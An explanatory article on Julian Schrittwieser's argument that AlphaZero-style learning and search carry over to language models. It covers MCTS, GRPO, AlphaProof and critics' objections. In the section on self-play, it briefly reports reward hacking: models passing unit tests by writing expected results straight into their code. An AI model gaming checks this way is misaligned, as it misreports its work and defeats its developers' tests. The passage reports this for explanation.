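# Julian Schrittwieser's view that lessons from AlphaZero-style reinforcement learning carry over to language models

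## How AlphaZero learns and how language models are trained

Julian Schrittwieser is an AI researcher who helped build AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, the game-playing programs of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Since October 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He argues that language models can pass human level the same way those programs did, through learning combined with search and reinforcement learning on outcomes that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts, receives a reward for the result, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

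The argument extends years of his own work. On his X profile, Schrittwieser also lists RL for Gemini, Google's family of language models, and AlphaProof, a program for mathematical proof. According to Google DeepMind (2026), AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's RL and search. In 2021 he told The Stack Overflow Podcast that since AlphaGo he had been "pushing this line of algorithm to be more general". It is hard to judge whether the approach extends to language models without knowing how each kind of system learns, because the RL usually used to train language models leaves out the central part of AlphaZero's.

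### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero starts out knowing only the rules of a game. It improves by self-play, learning from games it plays against copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the method, and Schrittwieser is one of the paper's three lead authors.

A single neural network takes in a board position, s, and produces two outputs. The policy, p, is a probability for each possible move. The value, v, is an estimate of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The network's weights are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless then.

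AlphaZero does not simply play the move that the policy likes best. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method that explores possible continuations one step at a time and spends most effort on those that look best so far. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of positions that earlier simulations have explored, and at each position s it takes the move a with the highest total of

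Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the value estimate, the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. U(s,a) is an exploration bonus. In it, P(s,a) is the probability that the policy gave the move, N(s,a) is the number of times earlier simulations took it, Σ_b N(s,b) is the sum of those counts over every move b in the position, and k is a constant that sets the weight of exploration relative to value. The rule comes from AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had presented two months earlier in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

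As an invented example, suppose that k is 1 and that 100 simulations have already passed through a position. The policy gave move A a probability of 0.5, and A has had 80 visits with an average value of 0.3. Its bonus is 0.5 × 10 / 81, or 0.06, for a total of 0.36. Move B has a probability of 0.05 and no visits, so its value counts as 0. Its bonus is 0.05 × 10 / 1, or 0.5, so the next simulation tries B. If the network then rates the resulting position at −0.4 for the player, B's bonus halves to 0.25, its total falls to −0.15, and A overtakes it again. The search thus occasionally tries a move with a low policy probability, but tries it again soon only if the first result is good.

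When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy output gives the P values for the moves from there, and AlphaZero uses the value output to update Q and N for every move on the path to that position. If the position ends the game, AlphaZero uses the game's result instead of the network's evaluation. After the last simulation, it converts the visit counts at the current position into a set of move probabilities, π, and draws its move from them. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the root of the search so that the search can try any move.

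The game goes on in this way to its end, and the result, z, becomes a label for every position in it, seen from the side of the player to move. Each position now carries two targets, the search's probabilities π and the result z. AlphaZero adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the actual result and the value estimate. The second multiplies each of the search's probabilities by the logarithm of the policy's probability for the same move and adds up the products. Because of the minus sign, this term is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the search's. The third term discourages needlessly large weights; θ stands for the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. The adjusted network then guides the searches in the next games, those searches produce better targets, and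 the cycle repeats. In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

AlphaZero's learning depends on the search choosing better moves than the policy that guides it. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" for this reason, and their Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero show the size of the improvement. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about three games in four. The program reached 5,185 with search. Its network alone, playing the policy's highest-probability move, reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. Even after 40 days of training to match the search's choices, the network had not learned to reproduce most of the strength that search added.

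### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The loop developed over several programs, and the first, AlphaGo, relied heavily on human play. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to predict expert moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It picked the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved the network with RL by having it play earlier versions of itself. Each move was rewarded with the final result for the player who made it, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. With a value network and tree search added, AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil.

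AlphaGo's search played better when the imitation network suggested moves than when the stronger RL network did. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans pick a diverse range of promising moves, whereas RL had concentrated on the single best one. Value estimates, however, were better when learned from the RL network's games.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. After three days of self-play, starting from random moves, it won by 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. This is the clearest evidence in the series that learning from results can pass a limit set by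 imitating people, though it comes from a game with exact rules and a definite winner.

AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with the same settings for all three except the amount of exploration noise. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and nothing the chess network learned was passed on to the Go network.

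AlphaZero's search still needed the rules of the game to determine which moves were legal, what position each move led to and when the game was over. This seriously limited its use outside board games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants among the fields where AlphaZero could not be used. MuZero, the program it introduces, learns a substitute for the rules. One learned function turns what the program observes into an internal state. Another takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from each state. The search then runs much as in AlphaZero. The internal state need not resemble the board, as long as it leads to accurate predictions of reward, policy and value.

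MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari video games. It still relied on the real game for the legal moves at the start of each search and for the results it learned from. MuZero showed that a program can look ahead usefully with a model it has learned itself.

The benefit of longer searches depended on the domain. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with searches up to 100 times longer than those in its training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate there. To test what search contributes to learning, they also replaced MuZero's training on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning, a standard RL method without search. That version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They conjecture that search provides a stronger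 learning signal. This is plausible, but one video game is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Pre-training and verifiable rewards

A language model also has a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. This resembles AlphaGo's first stage, with documents in place of expert games, though AlphaZero has no such stage. A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. In Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic describes its pre-training runs as the source of Claude's core knowledge and capabilities.

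RL comes afterwards. In an older form, a second network, the reward model, scores each answer roughly as human raters would. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether the answer is correct, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check can give. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists tests that code must pass and exact matches with a known mathematical answer. Acceptance of a proof by a proof-checking program would also work. *Tulu 3* also subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference copy, which keeps the trained model fairly close to where it started.

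Large-scale training of this kind leads models to write out longer chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems (*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, 2025). The resulting models are usually called reasoning models.

Most RLVR systems that the 2025 survey covers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. GRPO has no value network. The model instead writes a group of complete attempts at the same problem, the check gives each attempt a reward R, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the version with rewards of 1 and 0, in which the weight of an attempt is

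A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a model makes eight attempts at one problem and two are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, within limits on the size of a single update.

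*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that every token of an attempt gets the same weight. If a correct attempt runs to 1,000 tokens and 300 of them pursue a false start, those 300 still receive +1.73. If a wrong attempt goes wrong only in its last line, the sound steps before it still receive −0.58. These errors should partly cancel out over many problems and attempts, since good steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, but estimating the value of a single step this way takes a lot of attempts.

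The weights also depend on how hard the problem is for the model. With one correct attempt in eight, the success would get +2.65 and each failure −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the weights on problems where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

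Developers can choose among several variants, none of which includes a search. *PrAg-PO* (2026) averages the loss over all the tokens in a group rather than attempt by attempt, so a token in a long attempt counts as much as one in a short attempt. This is now a common choice in RL software. GRPO can also use a separate reward for each reasoning step, with each token weighted by the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. That gives finer guidance, but it requires a way to score the steps, which a check on the final answer does not provide. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which, unlike GRPO, trains a value function alongside the policy.

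AlphaZero, too, gets only one result per game, but in a chess game of 80 moves it also gets 80 sets of search probabilities. Each set comes from 800 simulations and gives the policy a specific target for that position. A language model that makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem gets only eight scores to spread over thousands of tokens. In this respect, the usual way of training language models with RL is closer to the RL stage of AlphaGo in 2016, where every move shared the result of its game, than to AlphaZero. It does not use tree search, which is hard to apply to text because each step offers far more continuations than a chess position does.

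## What Schrittwieser argues

Schrittwieser has made his case across papers, posts and interviews. He covers most of it in *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, a 23 October 2025 episode of the MAD Podcast, hosted by the investor Matt Turck. The episode's published show notes and chapter titles outline his positions but rarely give his reasons. The summary below combines them with his statements elsewhere.

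1. Learning combined with search can pass human level, and the method is not tied to any one game. Schrittwieser was already working to make it more general when he spoke to Stack Overflow in 2021. In October 2025, the interview listed "search + learning at scale" among the lessons for today's agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.
2. RL can lead to ideas that are not in the human data. The example in the October 2025 interview is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in 2016.
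3. Language models should combine pre-training with RL, rather than learn from nothing as AlphaZero did (October 2025).
4. RL on language models can use several kinds of reward, and it makes agents more robust (October 2025).
5. Progress is exponential, and in the near term it will probably be fast but smooth, without a sudden jump (a blog post of September 2025 and the October interview).

His most direct example of the transfer is AlphaProof, which he announced on X in July 2024 and explained on his blog in November 2025.

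The evidence supports attributing to Schrittwieser the view that RL on top of pre-training can take language models beyond imitation, but not the view that they must search a tree of continuations to get there. The outline of the interview mentions search for language models only in one general phrase. Its other topics on training are about RL in general, such as rewards, stability, data and the amount of computing, and don't include self-play or MCTS for language models. AlphaProof does use a tree search, but it is a specialised program.

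### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally avoided playing so early. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played the move at about one in 10,000. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and players came to admire the move.

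AlphaGo could choose such a move because it used search and self-play as well as human games. Its policy, trained on human games, gave the move a very low probability. The search tried it anyway and rated it above the moves a person would have played, using value estimates learned from AlphaGo's games against itself.

Move 37 is a closer precedent for language models than AlphaZero's achievements are, because AlphaGo also started from human data and then went beyond it. It is weaker evidence about RL without search. Under GRPO, a model learns only from the attempts it makes. If an idea has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in an attempt, it will appear in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight attempts.

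According to the show notes, the interview turned from Move 37 to whether today's models can produce "alien insights in code, math, and science". On X, Schrittwieser asked "Time for Line 37?", apparently above another user's post predicting that doubts that language models could produce a Move 37 would soon disappear, as doubts about AlphaGo had.

He does have an example from outside games. In 2022 he announced AlphaTensor, an agent based on AlphaZero that discovered new, faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). These algorithms are a better test of originality than a move in Go because anyone can check that they work and count their steps. But AlphaTensor's problem, like Go, had exact rules and an exact score.

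### Pre-training, rewards and agents

Schrittwieser does not conclude that language models should do without human text, even though AlphaGo Zero did better without human games. The show notes call pre-training plus RL "the recipe of the moment" and list what "RL from scratch", an idea associated with RL pioneer Richard Sutton, gets right and wrong.

A practical reason to start with pre-training is that a language model writing random tokens will almost never produce a correct proof or a working program, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Go programs don't have this problem, because even when two of them play at random, they finish the game and one of them wins, which gives them something to learn from at the start.

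Pre-training also limits what a model does. In an undated post on X, Schrittwieser described language models as simulators whose training data determine which agents they can simulate and how likely each one is to appear. On this view, a pre-trained model can imitate both good and bad mathematicians, and RL can make it imitate the good ones more often. Outperforming every mathematician in the data is a further step, for which AlphaGo's Move 37 is the precedent.

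The interview also covered "implicit world models" in language-model agents. A world model predicts the results of an action, as MuZero's learned functions do. If a language model has learned from text to make such predictions, such as what error a faulty command will cause, an agent can plan without a separately built model. But the parallel with MuZero is loose, because an ordinary language model lacks MuZero's explicit search and its training to predict rewards and values.

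Turck also asked why RL on language models took so long. The chapter title gives two reasons, stability and feedback loops. Pre-training uses fixed text, but in RL the model generates its own training data, so an update that makes the model worse also makes the next batch worse.

The interview discussed four kinds of reward:

- human preferences, where people choose between answers;
- rubrics, which are written criteria that a grader applies to an answer;
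- verifiable rewards, as in RLVR;
- process rewards, which score the steps of an attempt as well as its result.

Verifiable rewards are the closest match to the result of a Go game. Rewards based on human preferences or rubrics depend on the judgement of a person or another model, which can be wrong. The success of the game programs is therefore weaker support for RL with these rewards, though Schrittwieser's view of RL for language models includes them.

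According to the show notes, Schrittwieser credits RL with making agents robust, a benefit that does not depend on search. The notes don't explain how this works, but the usual explanation is that a model that only imitates good work rarely sees what to do after its own mistakes. In RL, it makes those mistakes during training and gets the reward only if it recovers from them.

Schrittwieser extrapolates from growth in the length of tasks that models complete on their own. Global Advisors' *Quote* reports him as saying in the interview that this length doubles "every three to four months". He expected agents to work autonomously for a full day by 2026 and to reach expert level across many fields by 2027. The 2026 forecast has held up well on software tasks. According to Understanding AI, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026,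 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build tests long enough to measure it. METR's headline figures mark the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so they do not show that an agent can be trusted to work alone for a day. The trend also does not show how much of the improvement comes from RL.

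### AlphaProof

AlphaProof was Schrittwieser's last project at DeepMind. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes the full method. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a user proves a statement by entering tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved.

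AlphaProof treats this as a one-player game. The position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, each tactic is a move, and the player wins when no goals remain. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as text input and produces a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a chess position. The value is the negative of the estimated number of tactics the proof still needs.

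A tactic can be almost any string of text, so the search cannot list every possible move. Instead, it samples six tactics from the policy, discards those that Lean rejects, and merges those that lead to the same position. It samples more at positions it visits very often. Each branch of the tree is a complete proof step rather than a single token, which avoids much of the difficulty of searching through text.

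The search also needed a way to handle tactics that split a goal into several. A proof by induction, for example, has a base case and an inductive step, and both must hold. AlphaProof represents such a split with a special node in the tree, which takes the lowest score among its goals, that of the hardest one. If the base case needs 3 more tactics and the inductive step needs 20, the node's score is −20 rather than the sum, −23. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

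The same reasoning determines where the search goes next. AlphaProof converts a score V into a number between 0 and 1:

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

With γ at 0.99, the value that Hubert and colleagues used, the base case has a Q of 0.98 and the inductive step a Q of 0.83. At an ordinary node, the search favours moves with a high Q, which lead to short proofs. At a split, it uses 1 − Q, which is 0.02 for the base case and 0.17 for the inductive step. If we ignore the exploration bonus, the search therefore works on the inductive step first. This makes sense because proving the easy base case doesn't help if the inductive step fails.

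Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move, because Lean can return to any earlier position. It grows one search tree until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

AlphaProof's network started by learning from human material, first about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. In this respect AlphaProof is closer to AlphaGo and today's reasoning models than to AlphaZero.

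RL then required a great many problems. Every game of Go can start from the same empty board, but a prover needs statements to prove, and people had written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. A bad translation was still useful because it was a valid statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

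The system prioritized new problems and those it solved on only some attempts. When the search found a proof, the network learned to predict each tactic in it and the number of tactics remaining. The network learned nothing from failed attempts, whereas AlphaZero learns from every game. The finished proof leaves out the failed branches, so this training, unlike GRPO, does not reward false starts along with the good steps.

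The main RL stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far longer searches, so the training had improved the network itself.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time RL, which means it trains further on variants of a problem while trying to solve it. Gemini writes these variants, which include simpler versions, more general versions, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. Further rounds build on the most promising ones until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem, using the same loop as before. This is the part of AlphaProof closest to self-play, because the system makes up its own practice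 problems.

Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
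| Test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Test-time RL solved about 15 percentage points more of the problems than the 12-hour search, but it used 1,000 times as much computing. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from learning and how much from the extra computing.

AlphaProof's results also varied widely by subject. With the largest compute budget, it solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

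The same pattern appeared at the 2024 olympiad, where AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, but neither combinatorics problem. One of the three was the contest's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

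### What AlphaProof needed

AlphaProof is strong evidence that AlphaZero's combination of learning and search can work when the moves are text and the network has learned from human writing. But it worked under conditions that most uses of language models lack.

AlphaProof's most important advantage was a perfect checker, Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. AlphaProof could therefore train on its own successes without learning from false ones. Tests for a computer program can miss errors, and business plans and historical research have no comparable check. Lean also let the search undo any step freely, whereas an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file often cannot go back and try something else.

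People also had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Before the contest, DeepMind's automatic translator got 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems right on its first try, but only a third of those in combinatorics. Mistranslations did little harm in training, but in the contest they would have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong statement. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones before attempting a full proof.

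Each of the three solutions then took two to three days of test-time RL, while human contestants get nine hours for all six problems. Spending that long may be worthwhile for an important theorem, but hardly for an everyday request.

Competition problems also use a fixed set of known concepts. Hubert and colleagues call research mathematics a considerable next step because it involves building new theories as well as solving given problems. AI systems proved major research results in 2026, but AlphaProof's results do not show that its method would have been enough to prove them.

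## Why critics doubt that the method carries over

The doubts about applying AlphaZero's methods to language models concern tree search, self-play, the small amount of information in a reward, and the decision to start from human text. The critics discuss the approach in general and don't answer Schrittwieser by name. Three of them, Noam Brown, Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy, set out their objections in interviews they gave before Schrittwieser's MAD Podcast episode came out.

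### Tree search and text

Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google, spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo on a budget of about $10,000. In *Eric Jang*, a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explained why AlphaGo's search is hard to transfer to language.

A Go player has at most about 361 moves to choose from, and a game played to the very end lasts about 300 moves. A language model chooses from around 100,000 tokens at each step and may take thousands of steps. These figures give roughly 10^767 possible Go games, against 10^5,000 possible texts of only 1,000 tokens. No computer could search all the games or all the texts, so size alone can't be the obstacle. AlphaGo could handle Go's huge tree because the game has two features that Jang thinks are hard to find in text.

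AlphaZero's search relies on a network that estimates who will win from a half-finished game, so the search doesn't have to play each game to the end. The network can learn to do this because every game of Go has a definite winner. A half-finished line of reasoning is much harder to judge, since an argument that looks promising may fail at its last step.

AlphaZero's search also keeps returning to the same moves, so the visit counts in its exploration bonus build up. Jang points out that a language model will most likely never sample the same continuation twice. If a search samples 100 different continuations of one reasoning step, each has a visit count of 1 and a bonus of k · P · √100 / 2, or 5kP. The equal counts don't help the search choose between them. The bonus varies only with P, the model's probability for each continuation, so it favours the wording that the model already found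 most likely. Each value is also a single estimate, where AlphaZero would have an average. Jang fears that such a search would be too greedy and produce only "obvious thoughts that are correct" without solving the problem.

The best reply is to change what counts as a move, as AlphaProof did. It sampled a few whole proof steps and chose among those, so its search returned to the same steps. But it relied on Lean to reject invalid steps, and most writing has no such check. Jang accepts that the method suits some subjects better. Mathematicians often follow a line of thought, back up and try another, which resembles a tree, while a business negotiation has less of that structure. He says the "jury is still out" on tree search for reasoning and thinks looking ahead may return in a different form from AlphaGo's.

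Patel suggested another reply, that language models already search when they try an approach, abandon it after it fails and try another. Jang agreed that they do something like human reasoning without an explicit tree. This may be enough to solve hard problems, but it does not provide the training signal that AlphaZero's search does, which is a better target for the policy at every move. When a reasoning model backtracks, it only adds tokens to an attempt that still gets one score.

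Schrittwieser does not say that language models must search a tree, so Jang's objection does not refute his forecast. The objection does weaken AlphaZero as a precedent for that forecast, because without search AlphaZero would have lost its main source of improvement.

### Self-play without a clear winner

Noam Brown of OpenAI built the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit poker. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), he compared language models with AlphaGo stage by stage. Pre-training corresponds to AlphaGo's learning from human games, and the long reasoning that models now do before answering corresponds to its search. Brown thinks the analogy starts to fail at self-play, which looks like the obvious next stage.

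Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a minimax strategy, one that on average will not lose to any opponent, and Brown explains that self-play converges on it. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time. (The result depends on a suitable training method. A program that learned only to beat its latest version could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever.)

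Being unbeatable is clearly the right aim in Go, but less clearly so in poker. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average. Always choosing scissors wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round, but it loses every round if the opponent switches to rock. Poker programs use the safer kind of strategy, and Brown says a human expert can therefore win more money from a weak player than the programs do.

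Brown, who worked on the Diplomacy program Cicero, found that the approach he had used in poker, playing a strategy that no opponent can beat, did not work in Diplomacy. Diplomacy is a negotiation game for seven players, and players need allies. A good player has to understand the others and adapt to them, much as someone at a table of French speakers should speak French. People mostly use language models for cooperative tasks too, so an unbeatable strategy is of little use there.

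Brown's other example is mathematics. It could become a zero-sum game if one model set problems and another solved them, with the setter winning whenever the solver failed. The setter could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. That is hard for a language model, but practising it would not make the model a better mathematician. It is also unclear what winning would mean for an essay or a research report.

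Self-play can work outside zero-sum games if something other than the game determines which practice is useful. During test-time RL, AlphaProof practised on variants of a problem that people wanted solved, which kept the practice relevant. But people had to supply that problem, whereas self-play in Go needs only the rules.

Brown himself thinks language models can also improve where a computer cannot check the answer. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. There is no simple test for the best possible report, yet he considers the results very good and calls the tool an "existence proof". He argues that people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and that this is enough to guide improvement. The example shows that a model can be useful at such work. It is weaker evidence that a model can pass human level, because people's judgement becomes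 less reliable once the reports are better than the people judging them could write.

Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic like Schrittwieser, sets a stricter condition. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that RL needs a signal that is really true, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem or a passed unit test, which is a small automatic check on a piece of code. He considers people rather bad judges of which answer is better, partly because the length of an answer sways them. Even a clean signal can fail, as when models have learned to pass unit tests by writing the expected results straight into their code. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. AlphaZero could not do this in chess, because it could get the reward for winning only by winning the game.

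### One score for a long attempt

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who joined Anthropic in 2026, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that RL is a terrible way to learn and that everything else is much worse. He described a model as getting its supervision "through a straw", because training applies a single score to every token of an attempt, useful or not. Patel and Jang later borrowed this image.

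Patel put numbers on this in the interview with Jang. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average information in a right-or-wrong score, in bits, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the first term is 0.0100 and the second is 0.0014, for a total of about 0.011 bits per attempt. The model learns almost nothing from failing because it was nearly certain to fail. Training on the correct answer instead, as pre-training does with each token, provides −log₂ p bits, or about 10.

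| Success rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong score | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

Patel's example for the top row is an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that has to complete "The sky is". Guessing at random, it would need about 100,000 tries to produce "blue". In pre-training, the training text would supply the word at once.

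GRPO has the same problem because it needs groups that contain both a success and a failure. With eight attempts per group, only 0.8% of groups meet this condition when the success rate is 1 in 1,000, compared with 99.2% when it is 1 in 2.

Longer tasks give a model less information for the same amount of computing, because it can make fewer attempts and each still yields at most one bit. An agent that must work for two days before anyone can score the result will make very few attempts. In *Agentic World Models*, Wolfe describes the same limitation in language-model agents, which typically receive one reward for a whole sequence of actions. Rewarding individual steps helps, but Wolfe considers it only a partial solution.

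Jang finds AlphaGo's method elegant because its search produces better moves than the policy alone, even when the program is still weak. Training therefore doesn't depend on rare successes. The search's probabilities also carry more information than the chosen move alone.

The calculation shows that RL is very inefficient on problems the model almost never solves and much more efficient on problems it solves about half the time, but not that RL on language models must fail. Pre-training raises the success rate before RL begins, and developers can then choose problems of medium difficulty and move on to harder ones as the model improves. Bits also differ in usefulness. Much of the information in a page of text concerns the choice of words, while a score measures whether the answer is right, which is usually what the developer wants to improve.

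These replies work best for skills that a model can learn in small steps. If a discovery needs an idea that the model almost never produces, and no easier problem leads up to it, RL faces the situation in the top rows of the table. This is a problem for the claim that language models can pass human level, because a model trained on people's writing probably rarely produces ideas that people have not had.

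### Human text as a starting point

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main RL techniques and received the Turing Award, has more confidence in RL than Schrittwieser does but less in language models. When Patel suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that imitating people gives a model a good starting point for RL, Sutton answered "No".

Sutton argues that predicting text gives a model no way to find out whether it is right. The model learns what a person would probably say next, but without a goal there is no right thing to say. As he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, "there's no ground truth". An agent that acts in the world can compare what it expected with what happened, so he thinks "the scalable method is you learn from experience".

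Sutton had made a related case with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". "Predominantly" allows for some human data at the start, so the essay is closer to Schrittwieser's position than Sutton's answer to Patel is.

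Sutton had not softened his criticism by 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and called synthetic data (computer-generated training data) "a big mistake". He also cited the "big world" hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. If so, no agent can learn everything it needs beforehand, and it has to keep learning while it acts. A large stock of text or artificial problems would not replace that learning.

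Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) share the suspicion of human text. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, they tested language models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and concluded that the models' reasoning was overfitted to their training data, so it did not carry over well to unfamiliar settings. They propose using rewards from the first stage of training. Their results show a weakness in language models but do not show that starting with rewards would fix it.

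Go seems to favour Sutton, since AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo by doing without human games. But Patel (2025) points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which used none, both became superhuman. Human data may have made AlphaGo weaker than it could have been, but it did not keep the program at human level. Patel sees imitation and RL as complementary and compares pre-training data to fossil fuel, a limited resource that can still help a society reach its next source of energy. He accepts some of Sutton's criticisms, including that today's models do not keep learning after training, but thinks new techniques could fix this.

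In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown recalled that removing human data was the dominant idea in RL from 2017 to 2021. It worked in Go but not very well in the video game StarCraft, he thinks because StarCraft has so many possible actions. Language has an enormous number too. Brown believes that RL from scratch could work in principle, given a big enough network and enough training, but that it is impractical and the wrong path for the foreseeable future.

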